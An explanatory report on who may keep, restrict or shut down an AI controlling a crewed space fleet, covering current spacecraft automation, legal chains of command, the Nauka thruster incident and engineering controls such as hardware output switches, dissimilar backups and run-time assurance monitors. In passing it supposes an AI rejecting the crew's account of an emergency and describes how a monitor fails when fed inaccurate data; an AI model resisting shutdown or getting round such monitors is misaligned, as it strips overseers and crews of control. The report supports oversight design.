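# Governing the AI that controls a crewed space fleet: who may keep, restrict or shut it down, and how they decide in an emergency

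## What an AI in control of a crewed fleet would do, and what exists today

A controlling AI is software that chooses and carries out actions on a vehicle's vital systems, such as steering, power and air, rather than only advising the crew. In a crewed space fleet, it would point each ship, fire its engines, distribute its electricity and keep its air breathable. Governing such an AI means choosing whether to keep it (leave its powers as they are), restrict it (take some of them away) or shut it down. Somebody needs the authority to make that choice, and in an emergency they may have only minutes or seconds.

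No AI controls a crewed space fleet today, so anyone working out how to govern one has to reason from the nearest real cases. These are warships, airliners, the automated spacecraft that now carry astronauts, and company and government oversight of AI on the ground. None is a full match, but the spacecraft come closest because their crews already depend on software to stay alive.

### What flies a crewed spacecraft now

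Conventional automation does most of the flying by applying rules that engineers write before the mission. Orion, the capsule that took four astronauts around the Moon on NASA's Artemis II mission in April 2026, runs more than 750,000 lines of code on its main flight computers. That code controls power, communications, navigation, temperature and propulsion, according to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, and it keeps working when the ship loses contact with Earth.

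The crew can take over Orion manually at any time, and mission control can adjust the software's operation when something unforeseen happens. KPRC Click2Houston's *Inside Artemis II* (2026) reported during the flight that controllers in Houston can command much of the vehicle from the ground. Astronauts also train in when to override what the automation is doing or is about to do, and NASA's rules for crewed vehicles require that they be able to.

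Manual control usually means the crew can bypass automation and control the vehicle directly, but on Orion it is only partial. An astronaut twists a hand controller to point the ship, and the flight software works out which of 24 thrusters to fire and when, according to NASA's guide to flying the ship. In the first piloting test of Artemis II, the crew steered by hand for about 70 minutes near a spent rocket stage, and an automated engine burn then backed the ship away, NASA reported.

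The two American capsules built to serve the International Space Station follow the same pattern. SpaceX's Crew Dragon docks by itself, but the crew can take control and pilot it if necessary, according to NASA's *SpaceX spacecraft and vehicle guide* (2021). Before Starliner had carried anyone, Boeing (2024) described it as "fully autonomous", able to detect and isolate its own faults, with 64 jets placed so that others can take over if one misfires. On the first crewed flight, later that year, five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station. This was more than the automation could handle, and the astronaut Butch Wilmore had to fly by hand, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

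Ground controllers play a larger part in running the station itself. In Smithsonian magazine's *We Control the Space Station*, controller Lauren Cooper explains that onboard software ordinarily controls which way the station points, but operators in Mission Control must take over for events such as crewed dockings. Her training took two years, much of it in simulators where instructors gave her team one failure after another to handle. Such teams also manage life support, electrical power, computers and propulsion, according to NASA's outline of flight operations. They work around the clock under a flight director, who leads the flight controllers and is responsible for the safety and success of the flight. NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book edited by a flight director, explains that they do much of their work before anything goes wrong, when they train the crew, develop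 procedures and write the rules that guide the mission.

### Where AI comes in

AI in the narrower sense, meaning software that learns from data or works out its own plans, plays a much smaller part and has advanced furthest on uncrewed craft. In 1999 a NASA program called Remote Agent ran the high-level operations of the Deep Space 1 probe. More than two decades later, a machine-learning system on OPS-SAT, a European test satellite, used only camera images to control where the satellite pointed. Both examples come from *AI Pilots*, a Space Ambition newsletter that treats them as steps towards AI pilots. They show that AI can control a spacecraft, but they give little evidence about whether it can do so safely with a crew aboard, because a mistake on an uncrewed probe loses only money and data.

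Robotic explorers on uncrewed missions make thousands of decisions without human input, such as how to cross a stretch of ground, according to The Space Review. Yet *Exploration on autopilot* (Stahl, 2025) reports that every active mission still relied on human control in March 2025, and that experts on Earth often stepped in to keep probes on track. Both can be true if the machine chooses the route to a destination set by people, who then monitor the result.

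The cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, who landed in July 2026 after eight months on the International Space Station, said that its AI systems were still being tested and had not yet become real assistants to the crew. Their developers would have to adapt them to the station's noise, its jargon and the crew's mixture of Russian and English, he told a Russian state news agency, as reported in Sputnik's *俄宇航员：国际空间站上的人工智能系统尚未真正成为乘组的助手* (2026). This is one man's experience, but it concerns AI that helps astronauts with their work, which is a far smaller job than steering the station or managing its air.

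In 2020, ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?* reported that Jeremy Frank, who led a planning and scheduling group at NASA's Ames Research Center, had called self-piloting spacecraft a long way off. AI on the ground has changed enormously since then, but its role on crewed ships has changed little. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, says this is because AI is not yet intelligent enough to steer through the unknown and keep travellers safe. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, concludes that AI should do the heavy computing while human experts on the ground make the final decisions. Both are journalists' judgements, and at the present pace of AI progress, any judgement of its ability may soon be out of date.

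No AI of this kind is known to control steering, power or air on a crewed ship. NASA's description of Orion's flight software, which the agency updated in September 2026, does not mention machine learning. So the real cases from spaceflight involve conventional automation. They are useful for questions of authority, such as who may take the controls and from whom, but less useful for questions of trust. Engineers can check a written rule against the result they expect, whereas a learned system may respond to a new situation with an action that nobody wrote down or tested.

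### Three roles, and what shutting down means in each

The stakes of keeping, restricting or shutting down an AI depend on its role. An adviser makes recommendations, and people act. A supervised controller operates the ship's systems while someone who can intervene watches. An autonomous controller operates them when nobody can intervene in time, perhaps because the crew is asleep or incapacitated, or because events move faster than people can react.

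| Role | Keep | Restrict | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The crew goes on using its advice | The crew uses it for some subjects only, or checks it against another source | The crew works from instruments, written procedures and mission control |
| Supervised controller | It goes on acting while people watch | It loses some systems, or waits for approval before it acts | The crew, the ground or other software takes over everything it was running |
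| Controller acting alone | It goes on acting with no one able to step in | People limit how long, or in which parts of the flight, it may act unsupervised | Other software has to take over without waiting for a person |

Restricting an AI often means moving it to a role with less authority. A crew that makes a controlling AI wait for approval can still use its knowledge, but the AI can no longer act on its own. The role can also change without anyone ordering it. Software that flies under supervision for days is in practice acting alone during the last seconds before two ships touch, if a fault then leaves the pilot too little time to respond.

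Office workers can wait when a faulty computer system is switched off, but a spacecraft crew may not be able to. Orion has to point its solar arrays at the Sun to get their full output of about 11 kilowatts, and batteries cover the gaps. If nothing controls the ship's attitude (the direction it points), the arrays can drift out of sunlight, the batteries run down, and eventually everything that runs on electricity stops, including the equipment that keeps the air breathable. The flight computers also operate the valves, heaters and thrusters through the units that power every component. Shutting the computers down therefore disables the hand controllers too, unless another computer is there to read them, so Orion carries a backup with independently written software.

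Shutting down the AI on a crewed ship means handing its work to another system or the crew, so whoever orders the shutdown has to know what will take over and whether it is ready. Keeping a suspect AI running for an hour can be safer if the only alternative is a tired crew working valves by hand. It can also be safer to shut the AI down early, while its successor is working properly and the ship is in a quiet part of its flight.

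### What a fleet adds

The nearest thing to a fleet in 2026 is the traffic around the space station. On October 1, according to NASA, six ships were attached to it: two SpaceX Dragons, a Northrop Grumman cargo ship called Cygnus XL, a Russian Soyuz and two Russian Progress supply ships. Three operators ran them. Artemis III, a crewed flight planned for Earth orbit, will involve three spacecraft, according to a headline alongside David (2026), *Artemis II pilot thanks NASA for letting him fly Orion by hand*.

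When a ship and a station have different owners, each owner runs its own control room. When a Dragon brought the Crew-13 astronauts to the station that same day, SpaceX monitored the capsule's automatic manoeuvres from Hawthorne in California while NASA monitored the station from Houston, collectSPACE reported. The arrangement goes back at least to Crew Dragon's first flight with astronauts, in 2020, when SpaceX commanded the capsule from Hawthorne, according to eoPortal's *Crew Dragon*. It works because each side knows beforehand what the other will do. Cooper's team plans for months, and may have to turn the whole station backwards or belly-forward so that an arriving ship can reach its port. If one owner shut down the AI on the arriving ship when it was a few metres out, the people on the station would bear much of the danger from a decision they had not made.

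One ship can also rescue another's crew. After Starliner's thruster failures and helium leaks, NASA moved Wilmore and his crewmate Suni Williams to Crew-9, a SpaceX Dragon mission, for the journey home. The rescue depended on a second ship that did not have the first one's faults. Dragon and Starliner are built by different companies and use different hardware and software.

A fleet that ran the same AI on every ship would give up some of that protection. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw disables several copies of a system at once. If an AI misjudged a certain sensor reading on one ship, its copies might well make the same mistake on the others, including the ship meant to help. But with shared software, people can learn from one ship's fault before the next ship meets it, and correct every copy. Whoever governs the fleet therefore has to decide what to do about the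 AI on the other ships as soon as one copy goes wrong. The six vehicles at the station offer no guide to that decision, since no one AI runs on all of them.

### Seconds, weeks and months

How long people have to decide depends on what has gone wrong and where the ship is. The shortest decisions take seconds to minutes. When one of Orion's flight computers disagrees with the others, it stops sending commands, resets itself and rejoins them within 22 seconds. Engineers chose this response years earlier and programmed it in, so nobody votes on it during the flight. People can take part when there is slightly more time. On Artemis II, a warning of a suspected cabin leak came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. The pilot, Victor Glover, recalled in *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026) that getting it five minutes later could have changed everything. If an AI had controlled the ship,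 the crew might have had to assess the leak while also deciding whether to believe the system that reported it.

Other decisions allow hours to weeks. Once Starliner had docked, its crew had a safe place to live while engineers studied the thrusters, so NASA had weeks to decide whether the capsule should bring them home. A fleet would face a similar decision if its AI behaved oddly and then recovered. Specialists could examine the records and compare the sister ships before anyone restricted the AI. They would have time for this only if the crew had somewhere safe to wait or a trustworthy way to fly in the meantime, and a ship between planets may have neither.

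Deciding whether a system should carry people at all takes months. After Starliner's 2024 flight, NASA and Boeing restricted the vehicle, as one might restrict an AI. They agreed that its next flight would carry cargo and no crew, and they cut the firm order from six missions to four. An investigation then blamed poor engineering oversight at Boeing and a NASA culture that had put the company's success ahead of technical rigour. NASA classed the 2024 flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The cargo flight was planned for no earlier than April 2026, but Spaceflight Now reported in June that it still had no date and could be up to a year away.

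## Who has legal and command authority over the AI

On a crewed ship, authority over the equipment runs from the crew to their commander, then to a flight director on the ground, programme managers, the head of the space agency and a government. A company that built or operates the ship may also hold some authority. An AI that controls the ship would be part of its equipment, so the existing rules are the best available guide to who could keep, restrict or shut it down. Those rules vary by flight. A NASA crew going to the Moon comes under one US regulation and a NASA astronaut on the International Space Station under another, while a company's flight for private customers may come under neither.

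### The commander of a NASA mission

Commanders have the widest powers on NASA missions that do not involve the station. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Space Flight* rules (14 CFR 1214.7) give these commanders "absolute authority" to do whatever they think necessary to keep order, keep everyone on board safe, and protect the spacecraft and its payloads. They may use any reasonable and necessary means, including physical force. Their authority covers everyone aboard, regardless of nationality, and all of the mission's "spaceflight elements, payloads, and activities." An AI that steered the ship would almost certainly count as one of those elements, so a commander who believed it endangered the crew could order it shut down.

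NASA first issued the rule in 1980, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) still gave this authority to the "Space Shuttle commander". In July 2016 NASA replaced that version with one for NASA commanders in general (SpaceRef, *NASA Final Rule*, 2016). The current text still deals mainly with people. For example, a commander may restrain someone on board until that person can be handed over to the authorities.

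Outside emergencies, the commander answers to the flight director. If the commander had only a vague suspicion about the AI, the flight director would decide whether to stop it steering the ship. In an emergency, the commander could act first. But the regulation does not define an emergency or name the person who decides that one has begun. Suppose the AI made an odd manoeuvre that engineers in Houston considered harmless and the commander considered a threat to the ship. The flight director and the commander could each claim the final decision, because they would disagree about whether there was an emergency. Flight rules, which are decisions written before the mission, could prevent this by listing the AI behaviour that counts as an emergency.

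Under the rule, NASA also lists the other crew members before each flight in the order in which they would take command. The NASA Administrator, who heads the agency, or someone the Administrator designates, determines whether a commander is unable to do the job and must give it up. Because this power concerns inability, it probably would not cover a fit commander who refused to shut down an AI that headquarters distrusted. If a commander collapsed while the ship was out of contact, the next in line could get a prompt decision only if the Administrator had already designated someone aboard to make it.

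An AI could not take over as commander, because the commander has to be a trained NASA astronaut and the regulation defines the flight crew as the people aboard. If all of them were incapacitated, the AI might keep flying the ship, but only people on the ground could decide whether it should continue.

Ordinary crew members have no separate power over the ship's systems under this rule. They must follow the commander's orders, and anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine or prison. A pilot who took manual control from an AI would be using the commander's authority.

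### Why the flight director leads on the space station

The rule on NASA commanders excludes missions related to the space station. Crews there follow a code of conduct that the station's partners approved and the United States added to its Code of Federal Regulations in December 2000. The code makes the station commander the highest authority among the crew and responsible for their safety. The commander has authority over the station's modules, equipment, payloads and people, but must use it consistently with the authority of the flight director, who also handles anything outside the commander's authority.

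A flight director is always in charge of the station. The commander works under the flight director and follows the flight rules, which are meant to reduce the need for discussion during the mission. The commander may still change the crew's routine on his or her own authority to deal with a contingency, urgent safety work or a critical flight operation.

Under the code, crew members need the flight director's permission to alter or remove equipment, unless doing so is necessary to protect the immediate safety of the crew or the station. Suppose an AI ran the air supply and let carbon dioxide build up over a day. The commander would report the problem, and the flight director would decide whether to restrict the AI. If the AI suddenly began venting air into space, any crew member could disconnect it at once.

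This arrangement suits a station that is usually in touch with the ground. A crew too far away to get a timely answer would need more authority of its own. *Governance, Authority, and Chain of Command in Crewed Space Voyages*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, asks whether such voyages need a military type of command or a civilian one, such as a democratic system.

### Programme managers and the agency

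Programme managers have most influence before a flight, when they decide what will be on board. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) between NASA and the Russian Space Agency sets out how the two agencies would develop and run the International Space Station. It provides for a plan for each period of operations that lists changes to onboard hardware and software. Planners settle the first version two years before the period starts. Under that system, anyone who wanted to install a controlling AI, or remove one for good, would have to get the change into the plan.

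Managers can also restrict an AI that is already flying. The station's code of conduct requires crews to obey the programme's rules and management policies, so managers could, for example, write a policy barring the AI from controlling the thrusters. But the commander answers to the flight director when directing the station from minute to minute, and the code does not explicitly place programme managers between them.

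The agency itself decides whether a system is safe enough to use. Under the memorandum, NASA certifies the station as a whole, while the Russian agency certifies its own modules. NASA made a similar judgement about Starliner when it agreed with Boeing that the capsule's next flight would carry no crew. An agency could likewise limit an AI to cargo flights until the agency trusted it more.

### What the Outer Space Treaty requires of states

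Governments have authority over the agencies, and their basic duties in space come from the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty*. Under Article VIII, the state that has a spacecraft on its registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the craft and any personnel of it while they are in space. That state could pass a law requiring the operator to shut down a ship's AI, even one written by a foreign company. But this legal power does not guarantee that anybody can get a command to the ship.

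Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. It requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty" (text reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*). Such responsibility is unusual, because states do not normally answer for private companies' actions under general international law. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), by a working group of lawyers, concludes that states also remain responsible when companies use AI. If a company's AI fired a ship's engines by itself, the state could not avoid responsibility on the grounds that no human had ordered it.

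Article VI is less clear about how closely a state must supervise an AI that acts alone. It does not require a person to watch every action, which would be impossible when the AI reacts within a second. A lenient reading would accept a licence, regular reports and an investigation after any accident. A stricter one would also require someone under the state's authority to be able to intervene. The stricter reading is more convincing for a crewed ship, because a government that could not restrict an AI it had licensed would struggle to show that it was supervising it. Where nobody could intervene in time, the state could still set limits beforehand on what the AI may do and inspect its records afterwards.

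The treaty also does not define the "appropriate" state. Most legal scholars think it is at least the one with jurisdiction over the spacecraft. The International Institute of Space Law gives the example of a satellite that one country operates using AI maintained by a company in a second country, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. Its working group could not agree on which state should supervise it. One member argued that the developer's state could be responsible, since it may be the only one able to oversee maintenance and updates. That argument holds only if writing the software counts as a space activity, and some lawyers regard it as work on Earth, like building a solar panel. Other members chose the state that deploys and operates the spacecraft.

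The operator's state is the better choice in an emergency because it has authority over the people who can send commands to the ship. The developer's state may matter more afterwards, when somebody has to correct the AI. If the fleet's ships are registered in several countries, each government could order a shutdown on its own ships, but none would have jurisdiction over them all.

Operators have another reason to want the final decision on shutting down an AI, because they may have to pay for its mistakes. If an AI-controlled ship damaged another country's spacecraft in orbit, the injured state would have to prove fault under the 1972 Liability Convention. The working group considers it unsettled whether the operator or the developer would be at fault. For a satellite sold in orbit, it recommends that liability pass to the new operator, who controls the mission and is best placed to manage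 its risks.

### Split ownership and the Nauka emergency

When several countries own parts of one spacecraft, they also divide the power to switch off its systems. Each partner in the International Space Station keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registers and over its own nationals. Under the 1998 memorandum, NASA and the Russian Space Agency each supply the flight software for their own modules. Houston coordinates the whole station, and Moscow shares in commanding it. The partners are supposed to write emergency procedures together and consult about anything those do not cover. If they cannot consult or agree in time, NASA makes the decisions needed to protect the station and its crew.

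On July 29, 2021, this authority did little to help stop a runaway module. About three hours after Nauka, a 20-tonne Russian laboratory, docked that morning, its thrusters began firing as if to pull it away from the station. Roscosmos, as the Russian space agency is now called, blamed a brief software failure that triggered a command to withdraw, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire* (2021).

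Zebulon Scoville had just taken over as flight director in Houston when two warnings appeared. He recalled in a New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, that he declared a spacecraft emergency, his first in seven years in the job, but there was no way to turn off the thrusters. The new module, Nauka, could take direct commands only from a ground station in Russia, and the next pass over Russia was 70 minutes away. Scoville explained on Twitter that controllers had not yet established a way to command Nauka through the space station.

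But they could use other engines. Houston handed control of the station to Moscow, according to Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021). Thrusters on Zvezda, an older Russian module, pushed against Nauka's, followed by those on a docked Progress cargo ship. The New York Times article attributes the Zvezda firing to the crew, while *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* reports that the station detected the problem and fired the thrusters automatically. Meanwhile, controllers on the ground locked the solar arrays in place and astronauts secured the radiators.

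Nauka's thrusters died down after about 15 minutes, reportedly because they ran out of propellant. The station turned about 540 degrees, far more than the 45 NASA first announced, and went without attitude control for 47 minutes. It was steady again before controllers in Moscow could send Nauka a command.

So nobody could command Nauka during the critical minutes. The flight director in Houston had authority over the whole station but no link to the new module. The controllers in Moscow were entitled to command it but had no ground station in range. If an AI had been running Nauka, NASA could have lawfully ordered it shut down, but the order would have had no effect. The fault ended quickly, and the seven people aboard were never in danger, according to Scoville. A fault in an AI that controlled air or power might last much longer.

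Partners may also disagree about how much risk to accept. In June 2026, Roscosmos decided to try to repair a leaking tunnel attached to the Zvezda module, which involved cutting away a bracket. Scientific American's *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks* (2026) reported that NASA thought this dangerous enough to order five people into a docked Crew Dragon. The five included a Russian member of the Dragon's crew, while two other cosmonauts stayed outside the capsule to do the work. Roscosmos then postponed the repair, and NASA let everyone out. NASA protected the crew while its partner decided what to do with the module. It might have to do the same if a partner insisted on keeping an AI that NASA wanted to shut down.

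In July 2024 the two agencies signed an agreement on who would do what if the station had to leave orbit earlier than planned, including joint control of its altitude and orientation, according to Interfax (2024). The owners of a fleet could likewise agree in advance on when to shut down one another's AI.

### Company control rooms and NASA's

NASA holds the whole chain of command for Orion. Its controllers in Houston command the capsule under a NASA flight director, and the NASA Administrator has authority over them all. SpaceX, however, runs Crew Dragon from its own control room in California, so if NASA wanted to restrict Dragon's software during a flight, SpaceX's controllers would presumably have to send the command.

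Under the 1998 memorandum, whoever provides a vehicle also runs it outside a defined zone around the station, while joint planning applies inside that zone. But the memorandum is an agreement between space agencies, made 22 years before Crew Dragon first carried astronauts. SpaceX's exact powers would depend on its contract with NASA and on the flight rules, which set out how the authority of a visiting ship's commander relates to that of the station commander.

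A company that operates its own ship can quickly consult the engineers who wrote the software. But it has a commercial interest in keeping its system running, which could make it slow to admit a fault. An agency running the control room could have the same problem. The Starliner investigation criticised NASA's culture for putting Boeing's success ahead of technical rigour.

The rule that gives NASA commanders absolute authority does not apply to private flights licensed under the US commercial launch law. The commander of such a flight would need another source of authority, such as the company's procedures and its contracts with the people on board. The government would still have to authorise and supervise the flight under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

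A company that supplied the AI but did not operate the ship might have little formal authority but considerable practical power, because it could change the AI's behaviour through an update. The International Institute of Space Law recommends that contracts clearly divide responsibility between developers and operators. For a crewed ship, the contract should also require the operator's consent before the developer changes or disables the AI in flight.

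### Who could decide, and what the rules leave out

If lawyers treat a controlling AI as ordinary on-board equipment, the existing powers over it are roughly as follows.

| Who | What they could decide about the AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crew member | On the station, restrict it or shut it down at once if safety demands it; otherwise, act on orders | Station code of conduct; on other NASA missions, the commander's orders |
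| Commander of a NASA mission away from the station | Keep, restrict or shut it down in an emergency; otherwise, answer to the flight director | 14 CFR 1214.7 |
| Space station commander | Keep, restrict or shut it down when safety is urgent; otherwise, follow the flight director | Station code of conduct |
| Flight director | Keep, restrict or shut it down in normal operations | Both US regulations and the flight rules |
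| Programme managers | Whether it flies at all, and within what standing limits | Programme plans and policies |
| NASA Administrator | Whether a commander who seems unable to serve stays in charge of it | 14 CFR 1214.7 |
| NASA as the station's lead agency | Keep, restrict or shut it down in an emergency if the partners cannot agree in time | 1998 memorandum |
| State | Require any of the three, by law or through a licence | Outer Space Treaty, Articles VI and VIII |
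| Company that operates the ship | Any of the three, within the limits that its government and customers set | Licence and contracts |

Neither the two US regulations nor the Outer Space Treaty mentions AI. This omission matters little when a commander wants to shut the AI down, since the power to control equipment is probably enough, but it matters more when the AI is acting alone. The regulations do not establish whether a commander may delegate authority to software, who on board is responsible for what the software then does, or what the crew should do if the AI rejects their account of an emergency. An agency could settle much of this in its flight rules before launch, without a new treaty.

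## How to restrict or switch off the AI without losing the ship

Authority over an AI is of little use without a working way to limit it. Controllers faced a similar problem when they could not turn off the thrusters on the Nauka module. Engineers can build in several kinds of limits, from making the AI wait for approval to stopping it completely. The crew can reverse the milder limits in seconds and still use the AI's knowledge while they are in place. Stricter limits remove more of the danger, but they also disable more of the functions that keep the ship running and can take days to reverse.

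### Seven restrictions, from mildest to harshest

The times below are rough estimates, which draw on the Space Shuttle, Orion and the space station where those offer a precedent.

| Restriction | What the crew loses | How fast they can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Require confirmation for some actions | Speed, since the AI waits for a person who may be busy or asleep | Seconds |
| Cut the AI to advice only | All control by the AI; people or other software must carry out every action | Seconds to minutes |
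| Remove its access to particular systems | Its control of those systems and, if the cut includes sensor data, its advice about them | Seconds with a switch, longer with a cable |
| Return to an earlier version | Every improvement since then, and the AI itself during loading | Minutes to hours |
| Hand over to a simpler backup | Functions that the backup lacks, and often the last spare controller | Hours; in some phases of flight, not until landing |
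| Go to manual control | The crew's time and attention, and any precision beyond human ability | Seconds, if the AI has kept track of the ship |
| Stop it entirely | Everything the AI did, including monitoring and advice | Hours to days |

A crew does not have to try the measures in the table in order. If the AI proposes odd course changes during a quiet week, making it wait for confirmation may be enough. If it fires the wrong thruster just before docking, the pilot should switch straight to the backup or to manual control.

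Milder restrictions should be enforced outside the AI's own software, because a fault in the AI could defeat a lock inside it. On the Space Shuttle, each of the five main computers had an output switch on a panel above the commander's seat. In one position, the switch stopped that computer from sending commands to the thrusters and other flight-critical equipment, "regardless of what the software demands", according to NASA's *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook* (1994), a training manual. In orbit, crews kept the switch in that position for the computer that managed power, communications and similar systems, because that computer wasn't needed for steering. A crew could use the same kind of switch to let an AI run the air supply while making it physically unable to fire the engines.

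The crew can return to an earlier version of the AI only if there is a copy on board. Skylab, NASA's first space station, carried its flight software on a read-only tape in case the computer's memory lost it, according to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*. The Shuttle had two tape units, each holding several copies of all its software. Reloading the same version repairs a damaged copy but doesn't remove programmers' mistakes. For that, the crew needs a version from before the mistake was made. Airlines have dealt with a faulty update this way. Going back may not help with a machine-learning system, because the flaw could have been there from the start.

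Manual control has become less direct as ships have come to rely on computers. Chevers recalls in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that Apollo crews could bypass all the electronics and power the thrusters directly. The Shuttle's hand controllers, like Orion's, worked only through a computer.

People alone cannot replace the AI after a complete shutdown. NASA requires a crewed ship to perform vital functions without help from Earth. The ship must also be capable of safing, which means automatically putting a system into a safe state before anyone has diagnosed the fault. NASA's *Autonomous Operation* explains that safing has to work even if the crew is incapacitated.

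### The Shuttle's fifth computer

The Shuttle's crew could not fly it without software, so its designers had to plan for that software failing. Four of its computers ran identical software and checked one another continuously. If one broke down, the other three could fly the ship. But any programming error would be in all four, so a single error could make them all fail at once.

Testing could not rule this out. The four computers' software was more than 400,000 computer words long on the first flight. Trying every combination of its branches would have taken over 10,000 years of computer time, according to Humphrey and Price, in a companion paper to Chevers's. NASA therefore used a dissimilar backup, a second system built differently from the first so that one flaw is unlikely to make both fail.

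NASA had not originally planned a backup. It meant the fifth computer for tasks such as managing power, but an expert panel reviewed the Shuttle's landing tests and objected to the complicated way the four computers kept in step and to the lack of direct manual control. NASA then had separate contractors write independent backup software for the fifth computer, on condition that it did not make the main system less reliable or add much to crew training, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*. Managers expected to remove the backup after the test flights, but they kept it because engineers were still finding errors in the main software, at a rate that fell only gradually.

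The crew engaged the backup computer by pressing a red button on top of either pilot's hand controller, with about eight pounds of force. Circuits outside the computers then blocked the four main computers from sending flight commands and allowed the fifth, the backup, to send them. The main computers detected that their commands were not getting through, checked for the signal that the crew had pressed the button, and halted. The backup had been following the flight all along, and it took control of the ship.

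Flight rules determined when to press the button. *Data Processing System Principles and Interfaces* (Erminger and O'Roark, 1987) lists several cases, including a halt of all four computers and a loss of control, as judged by the commander. The rule for a Shuttle that strayed from its path changed during the climb to orbit. In the first 90 seconds, the crew was to engage the backup immediately, because engineers believed nobody could steer by hand under such strong aerodynamic forces. After that, the crew could try manual control first.

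Whether the crew could restore the four main computers depended on the phase of flight. If the computers had halted during the climb, the crew could recover them once the Shuttle was in orbit. The crew would first send a copy of the computers' memory to the ground so that engineers could find the error. The crew would then reload the software and flip a switch to return control to the main computers. NASA described the procedure as long and complicated. If the crew engaged the backup on the way down, it stayed in control until landing.

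The backup was less capable than the system it replaced. It had no manual control during the powered climb and no autopilot at any other time, and it handled unusual flight paths less well. No other computer could take over if it failed. It ran on a fifth computer of the same model as the other four, so its independent software gave no protection against a flaw in the hardware design.

Even separate teams can make the same mistake. Chevers describes a test in which the main and backup software agreed closely and both were wrong. The testers had reused data from the main system to save money, and they did more independent checks afterwards. When Chevers wrote in the mid-1980s, crews had never needed the backup, so his evidence for it comes from tests.

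### Orion's automatic changeover

Orion's backup differs from its primary system in more ways. Besides being independently written, the backup software runs on another type of computer with another operating system, according to Hirsh and Gupta's NASA presentation, *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)* (2023). It also uses a different compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, according to NASA's project summary, also titled *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)*.

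It is also much simpler, with fewer than 40,000 lines of handwritten code in 2023, about a twentieth of the main software's total. This makes it easier to check, but people have to send some commands that the main software would send by itself. The designers meant it to keep the crew alive for about three hours while someone restores the main computers. It can also complete a critical engine burn or a re-entry by itself, according to NASA.

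The backup sends commands all the time, but the ship uses them only if the main computers stop sending theirs. The switch is immediate, and no one has to press a button. This matters during launch, an engine burn or re-entry, when the ship may need a command before the main computers can restart.

NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements* call for a ship to survive at least one failure without catastrophe, and leave the choice between similar and dissimilar backups to the design and safety analysis. For a controlling AI, the argument for a dissimilar backup is strong. Even a different AI might share some of its mistakes if both had learned from the same data, so conventional software that can do only a few things is a better choice.

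Orion's backup takes over automatically when the main computers stop sending commands, so it would not step in if a faulty AI kept sending bad ones. The Shuttle relied on its crew to notice bad commands, which takes time. To stop one within a fraction of a second, the ship needs software that checks each command.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. It lets a ship use a controller that nobody has been able to verify, as long as a simpler one can always get the ship out of trouble. It works in four steps:

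1. The untrusted controller, such as an AI, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where the command would leave the ship.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple, verified controller could still bring the ship to safety from there.
4. If so, the ship carries out the command. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

In symbols, let *x* be the ship's present state (its position, speed and so on), *u* the proposed command, and *f*(*x*, *u*) the state that the command would produce by the next check. Let *R* be the set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the ship safe from then on. The monitor accepts the command only if

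*f*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *R*.

If the ship starts in *R*, every accepted command leaves it in *R*, so the simple controller can always bring it to safety. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the simple controller and the accuracy of the prediction. They do not need to know why the AI chose a command.

Take a ship approaching a station, with invented numbers. The ship is 20 metres away and closing at 0.4 metres per second. The simple controller can only brake, at *a* = 0.01 metres per second squared, and has to stop the ship at least 5 metres short. A ship closing at speed *v* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. If *d*′ and *v*′ are the distance and closing speed at the next check, 10 seconds later, the condition becomes

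*d*′ − *v*′²/2*a* ≥ 5.

Suppose the AI proposes accelerating steadily to 0.6 metres per second over 10 seconds. The ship would then be 15 metres from the station and need 18 metres to stop. Even with the brakes on, it would hit the station at about 0.24 metres per second, so the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller starts braking while there is still room to stop.

If the AI had proposed to coast instead, the ship would be 16 metres away at the next check and would need 8 metres to stop. The monitor would accept this because the ship could still stop 8 metres short of the station. It would reject a second 10 seconds of coasting, which would leave a gap of only 4 metres. The monitor would need a different rule for the last few metres, such as a limit on contact speed, because a ship has to touch the station to dock.

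The method depends on the monitor having accurate information. If half the braking thrusters had failed without the monitor detecting it, the coasting ship would need 16 metres to stop and would just reach the station. The monitor should have its own sensor readings instead of relying on the AI's reports. A drawback of a cautious monitor is that it will sometimes interrupt an AI that was about to do something clever and safe.

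Steering suits run-time assurance because engineers can calculate where a thruster firing will take the ship. A safety rule would be harder to write for an AI diagnosing a strange smell in the cabin, because the danger may be a wrong conclusion that leads the crew to do something harmful.

### An AI that may investigate but not act

A design published in October 2026 limits what the AI may do in diagnosis. Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026), two of whom work at NASA's Ames Research Center, describe it in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*. The agent uses a language model to help crews work out what an alarm means when they are too far from Earth to get immediate help.

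The design separates actions that gather information from actions that change the ship. The agent may choose from a fixed list of ways to gather information: questioning the crew, requesting data or sending a robot to look at something. Actions that change the ship, such as resetting a component, go through conventional software that always follows the same steps, and only with the crew's approval. The exception is safing (putting equipment into a safe state) that people approved in advance. When no crew is aboard, the system may carry out only reversible actions that people have already authorised.

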